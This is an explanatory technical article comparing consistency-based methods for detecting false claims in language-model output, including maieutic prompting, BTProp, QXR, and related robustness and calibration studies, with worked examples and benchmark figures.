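Maieutic prompting turns conflicting answers into a verdict by looking for the true and false labels that fit them best. Jung and colleagues treat this as a weighted MAX-SAT problem, in which each condition has a weight and some conditions conflict. A solver looks for the labels that satisfy the greatest total weight of conditions.

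Some conditions come from the model's answers about the explanations. If the model accepts an explanation and rejects its negation, the condition is that the explanation is true. Its weight depends on how differently the model answers the two questions. Let *p* be the probability of "True" for the explanation and *q* the probability of "True" for its negation:

weight = (*p* − *q*) / (*p* + *q*)

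The weight is 0.8 when *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.1, and 0.3 when *p* = 0.65 and *q* = 0.35. Only explanations at the ends of the branches get such a condition, because those are the ones on which the model's answers agree.

The other conditions are the entailments and contradictions that the NLI model finds, each with a weight of 1.

Suppose the claim is that the Berlin Wall fell in 1988. The model's reason for the claim is "East Germany opened the Wall in 1988", with a weight of 0.3. Its reason against the claim is "The Wall was still closed in January 1989", with a weight of 0.8. The table shows the best possible total for each verdict.

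| Condition | Weight | Claim true | Claim false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reason for the claim is true. | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The reason against the claim is true. | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| If the reason for the claim is true, so is the claim. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| If the reason against the claim is true, the claim is false. | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The verdict is "false", by 2.8 to 2.3. An "if" condition holds whenever its first part is false, so rejecting the weaker reason satisfies both relations. Accepting both reasons would break one relation and lower the total to 2.1. If the NLI model also labels the two reasons as contradictory, both totals rise by the same amount.

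A full tree with the claim and 18 explanations has 2¹⁹ = 524,288 possible sets of labels, few enough for a computer to try them all easily.

The method has two weaknesses. A relation weighs 1 and no answer weighs more, so the solver usually drops one of the model's answers before it drops a relation. A relation that the NLI model has mislabelled can therefore outweigh a correct answer. Weights also add up, so three versions of the same weak reason for the claim, each with a weight of 0.3, would count for 0.9 in total and outweigh the better reason against it.

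The output is also just a label. A margin of 0.5 isn't a probability, and margins from trees of different sizes aren't comparable.

### BTProp's hidden truth values

BTProp instead produces a probability. It treats the model's observable score for each statement in the tree as an unreliable measurement of the statement's truth value, which nobody can observe. Hou and colleagues call this a hidden Markov tree, and the calculation needs two tables.

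The first gives emission probabilities, which describe how often true and false statements get each score. The last column divides one by the other.

| Score | True statements | False statements | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 2.03 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.67 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| below 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

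(One sentence in the paper attributes the 0.65 to false statements, but the table is right and the sentence is a slip.)

The second table gives transition probabilities, the chance that a test statement is true if the claim is true and if it is false.

| Test statement | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | 1 | 0 |
| Consequence | 1 | 0.5 |
| Supporting premise (strict) | 0.5 | 0 |
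| Contradicting statement | 0 | 0.5 |

The ones and zeros follow from logic. Where logic doesn't determine the answer, the entry is 0.5, a value Hou and colleagues chose rather than estimated.

BTProp then works from the bottom of the tree to the top. For each statement *u*, it computes two numbers. β(*u*, true) is the probability of seeing all the scores from *u* downwards if *u* is true, and β(*u*, false) is the same if *u* is false. For a statement with nothing below it, these are just the two emission probabilities for its score. For any other statement, the rule for *z* = true or false is:

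β(*u*, *z*) = *p*(score of *u* | *z*) × Πᵥ [*p*(*v* true | *z*) β(*v*, true) + *p*(*v* false | *z*) β(*v*, false)]

The product runs over the statements *v* directly below *u*. Each bracket considers both possible truth values of *v* and weights them by the transition table. At the top, BTProp assumes that the claim was equally likely to be true or false before it saw any scores, so:

probability = β(claim, true) / [β(claim, true) + β(claim, false)]

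### How much each answer counts

The calculation is easier to follow using odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. Odds of 1 mean a probability of one-half, and odds of 2 mean a probability of two-thirds. Each test statement with no statements below it multiplies the claim's odds by a fixed factor.

If a claim is true, its consequence is also true and has a 0.65 chance of scoring 0.9 or higher. If the claim is false, the consequence is true half the time, so the chance is 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.485. A score of 0.9 or higher therefore multiplies the odds on the claim by 0.65 / 0.485 = 1.34. The other values are calculated in the same way from the two tables. Hou and colleagues do not report these figures.

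| Test statement | Score of at least 0.9 | Score below 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | × 2.03 | × 0.40 |
| Consequence | × 1.34 | × 0.57 |
| Supporting premise (strict) | × 1.52 | × 0.70 |
| Contradicting statement | × 0.66 | × 1.43 |

These effects are weak. When a model confidently accepts a consequence of a claim, the claim's probability rises from 50% to only 57%. BTProp's updates have to be small because false statements so often score 0.9 or higher.

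Some of the effects would be weak even if the scores were perfect. A contradicting statement that is certainly false only doubles the odds, like the certainly true consequence in the first section, while a consequence that is certainly false reduces them to zero.

Scores are combined recursively, so statements further down the tree change how much the ones above them count. Suppose a claim scores 0.95, which gives it a probability of 67%. A contradicting premise that also scores 0.95 lowers this to 57%. If that premise has a strict supporting premise of its own, also scoring 0.95, the claim's probability falls to 50%, because the supporting premise makes the contradicting one more credible.

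The parts of a split sentence need a different table because they depend on each other. If the sentence is true, all its parts are true. If it is false, BTProp treats every combination with at least one false part as equally likely. When the model scores both parts of a two-part sentence at 0.9 or higher, the odds that the sentence is true are multiplied by about 2.4. When it scores one part below 0.2, the odds are multiplied by 0.71. This drop is small because 12% of true statements score below 0.2, so one low score is only weak evidence that the part is false.

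### The Berlin Wall claim step by step

Corrections, the altered statements that the model produces by answering an open question, count for more. BTProp gives each one a score of 1 without asking the model, and Hou and colleagues tuned separate emission probabilities for these scores, 0.8 if the corrected statement is true and 0.2 if it is false. A correction that contradicts the claim multiplies the claim's odds by 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.4. A correction that repeats the claim is an equivalence and multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

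Suppose a model scores "The Berlin Wall fell in 1988" at 0.95. BTProp prompts it five times for the year the Wall fell. Three answers give 1989, which changes the claim to "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989", and two give 1988, which leaves it unchanged.

| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The claim's own score | 2.03 | 0.67 |
| One contradicting correction | 0.81 | 0.45 |
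| Two contradicting corrections | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Three contradicting corrections | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| One repetition of the claim | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Two repetitions of the claim | 2.08 | 0.68 |

BTProp's final probability is slightly higher than its starting one, although most of the model's answers contradicted the claim. One repetition more than offsets one contradiction (4 × 0.4 = 1.6), and the claim's own high score raises the probability further.

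The result therefore depends on how the tester treats vague answers. After an answer such as "the late 1980s", the model may return the claim unchanged. If one of the two repetitions came from such an answer and the tester leaves that repetition out, the claim ends up at 34% instead of 68%.

A model that has firmly learned the wrong year would repeat the claim all five times. The odds would then be 2.03 × 4⁵ = 2,080, which would give the false claim a 99.95% probability of being true.

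### Errors that come together

That result follows from the assumption that errors are independent. In the hidden Markov tree, each score depends only on the truth of its own statement, and the truth of each test statement depends only on the one above it. Five repetitions of a false claim would then require five separate mistakes, which is very unlikely, but in reality a single wrong belief produces all five.

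The same assumption affects correct answers. The three corrections to 1989 are copies of one statement, but BTProp treats them as three statements, any of which could be true while the others are false. If the tester counted them as one, the probability after the corrections would be 45% instead of 12%.

A related problem arises when the model offers several different corrections. For Adiele Afigbo, it produced three statements about when he died, at most one of which could be true. If the claim is false, BTProp's table gives each statement an independent 50% chance of being true, which implies a 50% chance that two or three of them are true.

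The correct rule would allow at most one true date. If there is a 50% chance that one of the three dates is right when the claim is wrong, all three corrections together would multiply the odds by 0.4, the same as a single correction. BTProp multiplies them by 0.4³ = 0.064. The large reduction may still be useful, because a model that gives three different dates is probably unreliable on the date. But that is a separate reason for doubt that the hidden Markov tree doesn't include.

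Premises are also rarely independent, because the model generates several of them to support one judgement. A tester can reduce this problem by merging duplicates, keeping one premise per line of reasoning, and limiting how many statements of each kind count.

### Emission values from another subject

The emission table comes from 120 biography examples, with scores from GPT-3.5. Hou and colleagues also used it for science passages and for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had a different prompt. They applied the values from biography sentences to premises too. Premises are statements that the model under test generated itself, so it may be more likely to accept them.

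How much this matters depends on how well the new model's scores separate true statements from false ones. If 90% of its true statements and 10% of its false ones scored 0.9 or higher, a claim with such a score should have a probability of 90%. If 90% of its false statements also scored that high, the score would not help tell them apart, and the probability should stay at 50%. BTProp would give 67% in both cases.

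The five bands cause a further distortion. A claim that scores 0.90 gets 67%, while one that scores 0.89 gets 38%. That is slightly lower than the 40% for a claim that scores 0.5, so a more confident answer can lower a claim's percentage in this range, probably because of chance in the biography data. A tester with enough labelled claims could fit a smooth curve that never falls as the score rises.

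The tester may also need to change BTProp's starting probability of 50%. If 85% of a model's claims on a subject are true, the starting odds are 5.67 instead of 1, and a claim with a score of 0.95 should get 92% instead of 67%. The change multiplies every claim's odds by the same number, so it doesn't affect their ranking, but it does affect where to put the cut-off and whether anyone should read the output as a probability.

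The tester could avoid most of these problems by estimating both tables on a few hundred labelled claims and test statements from the same model, subject and prompt. Without labels, the output is best used to rank claims.

### Finding the statement to give up

Sometimes the tester wants to know which statements cause a conflict as well as how it affects the claim. *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets* (He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) presents a method for this called QXR, which takes a set of statements that can't all be true and tries to remove as few as possible so that the rest can be. For a consistency test, the set would contain every statement the model accepted and the negation of every statement it rejected.

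QXR uses a language model as a judge and repeats these steps:

1. The judge decides whether all the statements in the set could be true together.
2. If they couldn't, QXR divides the set and asks about smaller groups until it finds a minimal conflict, a group that becomes consistent as soon as any one statement is removed.
3. It removes a small number of statements that includes at least one from every conflict found so far.
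4. It asks about the remaining statements again and stops when the judge finds them consistent.

Asking about groups of statements can reveal conflicts that comparing pairs would miss. "Kyoto is in Kansai", "Kansai is in Japan" and "Kyoto is not in Japan" can't all be true, but any two of them can. BTProp compares each test statement only with the one above it, and even an NLI model that compares every pair should find no conflict here if it judges only the text it is given. QXR would identify all three statements together as one minimal conflict. It can also need fewer questions than comparing every pair, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 statements.

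In one experiment, He and colleagues used sets of about 28 statements, based on edits to Wikipedia, in which they had planted two to six contradictions. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 in a single prompt for the largest consistent subset, it kept only 57.4% of the statements it should have kept. With QXR, it kept 96.8%. The other six models also kept more valid statements with QXR, but most lost a little precision.

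Models sometimes do better without QXR. On sets made from FEVER, a collection of claims about Wikipedia articles, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 98.4% of the valid statements when asked directly and 95.8% with QXR. On conflicting passages from web searches, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a slightly higher F1 without QXR (0.882 compared with 0.870). For the small sets in most consistency tests, a tester could reasonably try the single prompt first.

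In the Kyoto example, removing any one of the three statements would make the other two consistent, so the rule of removing as few as possible doesn't determine which one to remove. He and colleagues suggest weighting the statements so that QXR removes the ones with the lowest confidence, but they did not test this. If the model scored the three statements at 0.95, 0.97 and 0.60, QXR would remove "Kyoto is not in Japan", which scored 0.60. Similarly, the solver in maieutic prompting drops the reason with a weight of 0.3 to keep the one with a weight of 0.8.

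The cheapest removal isn't always the statement with the lowest score. Suppose the model accepts three statements about the Berlin Wall:

- The Wall fell in 1988 (0.95).
- The Wall fell in 1989 (0.90).
- The Wall was still closed in January 1989 (0.85).

The claim conflicts with both of the other statements, which are compatible with each other. Removing the claim resolves both conflicts and loses a score of 0.95, while keeping it means removing the other two, which have a combined score of 1.75. The claim should therefore be removed, even though it has the highest score of the three.

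Without the third statement, the same rule would keep the false claim and remove "The Wall fell in 1989", because 0.90 is less than 0.95. When two scores are this close, the tester should generate more statements relevant to the disagreement, such as whether the Wall still stood in the summer of 1989, before removing either.

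## How well these tests find false claims

Hou and colleagues compared BTProp with simpler methods on three labelled datasets: machine-written biographies, FELM-Science, and FactCheckGPT, which contains single-fact claims on mixed subjects. The best of the simpler methods was SelfCheckGPT, which compared each claim with 20 new answers to the original question. The table gives the AUROC of each method.

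| Claims | Model | One direct question | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FELM-Science | GPT-3.5 | 75.5% | 77.4% | 79.1% |
| FactCheckGPT | GPT-3.5 | 76.0% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| Biographies | GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 82.6% | 80.7% |
| FELM-Science | Llama-3-8B | 76.1% | 77.8% | 77.8% |
| FactCheckGPT | Llama-3-8B | 71.9% | 72.5% | 73.9% |
| Biographies | Llama-3-8B | 71.0% | 77.0% | 74.0% |

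BTProp did better than asking the model directly in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 7.6 percentage points. It did better than SelfCheckGPT in three, tied in one and did worse in the two on biographies. This is probably because a model that doesn't know the many dates and places in a biography tends to invent different ones each time, which SelfCheckGPT detects. A misconception about science is more likely to appear in every answer, so SelfCheckGPT is more likely to miss it.

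Despite the tie on FELM-Science, BTProp had a higher AUC-PR there than SelfCheckGPT with Llama-3-8B (48.2% against 39.5%), so it put more false claims near the top of its list of suspect claims. Asking the model to reason before judging did much worse on FELM-Science than asking it directly, with an AUROC of 56.3% for GPT-3.5, because the model accepted most statements.

Hou and colleagues say BTProp outperforms the best rival methods by 3% to 9% on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. Their table shows smaller gains in most cases, ranging from 0 to 3.4 percentage points in AUROC and from 1.5 to 6.6 points in AUC-PR.

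BTProp also had the highest F1 in five of the six comparisons, but the researchers tuned each method's cut-off for these scores on the test data. The methods' F1 scores also differ little on the biographies. With GPT-3.5, they range from 84.3% to 87.6%, while AUROC ranges from 70.8% to 82.6%.

All three collections contain text that another model wrote. In a separate test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote biographies and then judged the claims in them. A program called FActScore labeled each claim by checking it against an outside source. BTProp reached an AUROC of 76.5%, compared with 67.7% for a direct question. CCP, a method that uses the model's token probabilities, reached 75.8% and had a higher AUC-PR than BTProp (78.1% compared with 75.5%). This test did not include SelfCheckGPT.

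### What BTProp costs

Hou and colleagues say BTProp's main limitation is the time it takes. The number of requests grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, so they suggest expanding only selected statements. They also measured time against performance with GPT-3.5 on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. SelfCheckGPT improved less and less as they gave it more samples, so extra time alone would probably not have closed the gap with BTProp. They did not repeat this comparison on the biographies, where SelfCheckGPT was ahead.

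By a count of its steps, BTProp makes about 14 requests to test a claim with only altered statements: one to try splitting the claim, one to choose the strategy, one to score the claim, one to write a question, five to answer it and five to rewrite the claim. If it also finds two premises and treats each the same way, the total is about 47.

SelfCheckGPT needs 20 new answers and 20 comparisons to check a single claim, but it can reuse the answers for every claim in a text, so a text with ten claims takes 22 requests per claim. It can also make many requests at the same time, whereas BTProp has to finish one level of the tree before starting the next.

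### Maieutic prompting on its own tests and on BTProp's

Jung and colleagues reported much larger gains for maieutic prompting. On CREAK, a set of claims that combine common sense with facts about particular people and things, the method judged 85.2% of claims correctly, compared with 60.3% for asking the same GPT-3 model directly. The best competing method they tested, which has the model write down relevant knowledge before answering, reached 75.4%. On CSQA 2.0, a set of common-sense questions designed to mislead models, maieutic prompting reached 69.5%, compared with 54.1% for asking directly and 60.8% for the best competing method.

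The researchers chose their settings using the same claims that produced these figures, but the method did about as well on separate test claims, scoring 85.3% on CREAK and 68.3% on CSQA 2.0. The gains don't come simply from generating more text, because two of the rival methods used 20 explanations per question and a maieutic tree has at most 18. However, maieutic prompting also requires querying the model about each explanation and its negation.

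CREAK includes a "contrast" set of similar sentences with opposite answers. On this set, the lead of Jung and colleagues' method over RoBERTa-large, a model trained on the task, rose from 5 points to 16. Its lead over the best rival prompting method stayed between 9 and 10 points, so their claim that the method's lead grows on such pairs is true only of the comparison with RoBERTa-large.

In the BTProp experiments, maieutic prompting had a lower F1 than asking the model directly on both FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT. On FELM-Science, it scored 27.2% with GPT-3.5 and 22.9% with Llama-3-8B, compared with 42.1% and 44.0% for the direct question. On FactCheckGPT, it scored 35.0% and 39.8%. Its accuracy on FELM-Science with GPT-3.5 was 82.6%, but most passages there are true, so a method can miss many false ones and still have high accuracy.

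This comparison put maieutic prompting at a disadvantage. The method gives only a label, so Hou and colleagues could not tune a cut-off for it as they did for the other methods. They also used prompts written for CREAK to test claims about science. The original tests also left far more room for improvement than there was with GPT-3.5, because asking GPT-3 directly was only slightly better than guessing.

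All these models are older and much weaker than current ones. A newer model might answer direct questions so well that extra statements add little, or it might judge the extra statements better and make them more useful. Recent experiments on related kinds of consistency give some indication of which is more likely, although they don't test BTProp or maieutic prompting.

### Facts whose neighbours the model also knows

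After invented wrong answers had cut Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 33.8% on questions that it had always answered correctly, Xu and colleagues tested whether a model holds on to a fact more firmly when it also knows related facts, the neighbours. Their score for a fact with *m* neighbours is:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

Here *p* is the share of sampled answers to the main question that are correct, and *p*₁ to *p*ₘ are the corresponding shares for the neighbours. If the model always answers the main question correctly and its shares for four neighbours are 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, the score is 1 × 0.288^(1/4) = 0.73. If it gets one neighbour wrong every time, the score is zero.

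For each of four models, the researchers took facts that the model had answered correctly every time and ranked them by score. They then added misleading messages from other AI systems to the prompt and compared the top 35% with the bottom 35%.

| Model | Facts in each group | Accuracy lost, high scores | Accuracy lost, low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 233 | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3-30B | 250 | 17.6% | 28.8% |
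| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 161 | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 215 | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Every model ended up more accurate on the high-scoring facts. For Qwen2.5, the gap between the two groups was ten points, with a 95% margin of about seven points either way. The gap persisted in versions of Qwen2.5 from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, with no clear trend with size.

However, the neighbours may not cause the difference. When Xu and colleagues had another model rate the facts for popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for the high-scoring group and 4 for the low-scoring one. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model has probably read a popular fact more often, which could explain both why it resists misleading text and why it knows the neighbours. Comparing facts of equal popularity would help settle this.

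The score also measures how easily a correct answer can be changed, rather than whether a claim is true, because the model got every fact in the table right. Calculating it requires the correct answers to the main question and all its neighbours, so a tester without an answer key can't use it. Such a tester could instead count answers that agree with the claim, but Xu and colleagues did not test that version. A false claim with false neighbours could score highly on it.

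### Changing the text in front of a question

Wu and colleagues tested a kind of consistency that can be measured without an answer key. They added a harmless sentence on the same subject before a question and checked whether the model's answers changed. For example, they put "An artist might release an EP during any year of their career" before a question about which EP the singer Rosalía released in 2019. For each question, they collected 30 answers without added sentences and 30 with them. The score is one minus the distance between the two sets of answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

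The evaluation covered six sets of questions and 16 models, plus ten more models on the statistics questions only. The table gives the average AUROC over the 16 models. The other two methods are repeating the question unchanged and rewording it.

| Questions | Repeated | Reworded | Added sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (SVAMP) | 86.1% | 84.1% | 91.7% |
| Facts in long texts (FActScore) | 85.8% | 82.8% | 87.3% |
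| Programming (HumanEval) | 81.2% | 77.8% | 84.7% |
| Short factual questions (SimpleQA) | 79.2% | 77.3% | 82.3% |
| Common sense (CommonsenseQA) | 64.3% | 63.4% | 72.2% |
| High-school statistics (MMLU) | 57.7% | 54.7% | 59.7% |

Adding a sentence gave the best result on all six sets, beating repeating the question by 1.5 to 7.9 points. It improved calibration on SimpleQA more, cutting the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 39.3% to 16.6%. But repeating the question was slightly better for finding errors in long texts, with an AUC-PR of 73.1% compared with 70.1%.

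Rewording did worse than simple repetition every time. Wu and colleagues suspect that the model used to reword the text sometimes changed the meaning. If so, adding variety to a test helps only if someone checks that the variations keep the original meaning.

A model that guesses evenly among four options will do so with or without the added sentence. Its two sets of answers should then look much alike, which gives a high score even though the model is only guessing. This weakness in the score's definition could help explain why the two multiple-choice sets, common sense and statistics, had the lowest AUROCs.

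Within the Llama and Mistral families, the score generally predicted correctness better for larger models. This is a reason to expect consistency to remain informative as models improve.

### Claims that are consistently wrong

The main objection to all these tests is that a false claim may produce no contradiction. Wu and colleagues found many such cases among the statistics questions, where models gave the same wrong answer whatever text came first. They did not calculate how common this was. They grouped questions by whether accuracy and consistency were above or below the median, so the size of each group depends partly on the other questions.

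In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct estimate. They took factual questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA that Llama 3.1 8B or Gemma 3 12B had answered wrongly. They asked each question again, varying the wording, the instructions and how randomly the model chose its words. None of these variations added information.

When each question was reworded in ten ways, the model gave the correct answer at least once for 62% of its errors. For 36%, it never gave the correct answer and never expressed doubt. For the remaining 2%, it never gave the correct answer but expressed doubt at least once.

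The 36% is an upper limit on the errors that go undetected under these variations, because some models may have given a different wrong answer each time, which a consistency test would catch. Trying more rewordings can only lower the figure, though the results changed little after about ten.

This supports the usual reply to the objection, which is that more varied questions expose more errors. But a few questions can still fail to expose an error that some rewording would correct. Among such errors, Gemma answered the median question correctly in 17% of the 30 rewordings, and Llama in 13%. If the answers were independent, five rewordings would produce at least one correct answer 50% to 61% of the time, and ten would do so 75% to 84% of the time.

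A test can also expose a contradiction and still miss the error. Suppose a model scores a false claim at 0.95, and BTProp samples five answers to the open question. The model gives the right answer once and repeats the claim four times. The repetitions would outweigh the contradiction, and BTProp would give the false claim a probability of 99.5%. A tester who treated a single contradiction as a warning would catch this error but also flag more true claims.

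Complete detectors also miss many false claims. In tests by Yang and colleagues, MetaQA missed about half of GPT-4o's wrong answers. Kim and colleagues tested seven detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. On average, these missed 34% of the persistent errors and 36% of the correctable ones, though results varied widely between detectors. None of the seven used a tree of premises or altered statements.

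When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that let the model say "I don't know" if it was uncertain, the share of errors that persisted without any expression of doubt fell from 36% to 4%. In most of the other cases, the model expressed doubt at least once. The detectors missed half of the errors that remained. Testers should therefore always allow "I don't know" as an answer and count it as evidence of doubt.

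The benefit of using different kinds of test statement instead of more rewordings is less clear. A question about whether the Berlin Wall was still closed in January 1989 may draw on different information from a question about the year it fell, so it could expose an error that rewording wouldn't. But in the BTProp experiments, using the other strategies together with altered statements raised AUROC by only 1.7 points over altered statements alone.

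### False alarms

Related questions can also make a true claim look false. Xu and colleagues describe a model that always answered, correctly, that the Belfast and Moosehead Lake Railroad began in Belfast, in Waldo County, Maine. But when they asked whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it answered no. The answers conflict, and the second is wrong. If the railroad claim scored above 0.9 and its consequence, that Belfast is in Waldo County, scored below 0.2, BTProp would lower the railroad claim's probability from 67% to 54%.

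Another of their examples shows how a badly written question can cause the problem. The model could identify Queen Emma as a co-founder of the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii, but it answered "no" to "Is Emma remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii?" The question leaves out "Queen", so the model may not have identified the right Emma. The false alarm over Linux adoption in the BTProp experiments also began with an ambiguous claim.

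Hou and colleagues don't report how often BTProp flags true claims, but their figures for GPT-3.5 on FELM-Science allow an estimate. An F1 of 56.5% and an accuracy of 81.6% imply that BTProp correctly flagged about 12 of every 100 passages and misjudged about 18.

At most 16% of the passages in FELM-Science can be false. Flagging every passage is always one of the possible cut-offs, so a tuned F1 can't be lower than the F1 for flagging everything, and the lowest tuned F1 on this dataset is 27.9%. For every 100 passages, BTProp can therefore have missed at most about 4 false ones, and its other 14 or more mistakes were true passages that it flagged. On these figures, more than half of its warnings were false alarms, even at the cut-off that gave the best F1.

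That may be acceptable if a person checks every flagged claim, since BTProp would have found at least 70% of the false passages. It would be a poor basis for deleting or correcting claims automatically. The tester can reduce false alarms by choosing a stricter cut-off, but will then miss more errors.

### When a model judges its own answers

A model might also accept a false claim because the claim matches its own earlier answer. This is most likely in the same conversation, where the answer is still in the prompt. A new conversation removes the answer, but the claim may still have wording typical of the model, which could make the model more likely to accept it.

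MetaQA works partly because a model sometimes rejects a reworded copy of its own wrong answer. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, asking models to reconsider an answer in a second turn also usually helped. For the low-scoring facts, Qwen3-30B lost 28.8% accuracy to misleading messages without the second turn and 16.0% with it.

The test of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own biographies doesn't show how much recognition matters. A direct question had an AUROC of 67.7% on those biographies, compared with 71.0% on another model's. But the difference could have other causes, because the test on its own biographies used single claims, the other test used whole sentences, and the labels came from different sources. BTProp improved on the direct question by 8.8 points on the model's own text and by 3.0 points on the other model's, which suggests that it can help when a model judges its own text.

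An experiment could separate a model's recognition of its own wording from ordinary false beliefs. Two models would each write claims on the same subjects, then judge both sets. If each accepts more of its own false claims than of the other's, a program could reword all the claims and have the models judge them again. Acceptance should fall if it depended on familiar wording, but persist if it came from a false belief.

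### Judging a new test

A new test should first have to beat simpler methods that use as many requests. The count should include requests for generating and checking the test statements as well as scoring them. If a test makes 47 requests per claim, the comparison should include asking the open question 47 times and counting how many answers match the claim. This comparison would be especially informative for BTProp, because most of its advantage comes from altered statements, which the model produces by answering this kind of question five times.

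Results should be reported separately for each type of claim. With GPT-3.5, BTProp's average AUROC over the three collections is 1.4 points higher than SelfCheckGPT's, but BTProp scores lower on biographies. It would also help to separate out the errors a model makes every time, because a test can do well overall by catching only errors the model makes some of the time. Reporting the share of warnings that are false alarms would show users how much checking to expect.

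Small differences between tests need confidence intervals. With 500 claims, 75 of them false, an AUROC of 79% has a 95% margin of about six points either way. The margin on the difference between two tests of the same claims is usually smaller, because the tests tend to make some of the same mistakes. But it can still exceed the 1.7 points by which BTProp beat SelfCheckGPT on FELM-Science. To calculate this margin, a researcher can repeatedly draw a random sample of the texts, with repeats allowed, and compute the difference for each sample. The samples should consist of whole texts, because claims from the same text are often wrong together.

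The researcher should choose the cut-off and all other settings on one set of labelled claims and report results on another. Yang and colleagues came close by using a fixed cut-off of 0.5 for MetaQA, while Feng chose cut-offs on the test questions. The most realistic check uses claims about a different subject, such as choosing the cut-off on biographies and testing it on science, because someone without an answer key has no labelled claims to tune it on.
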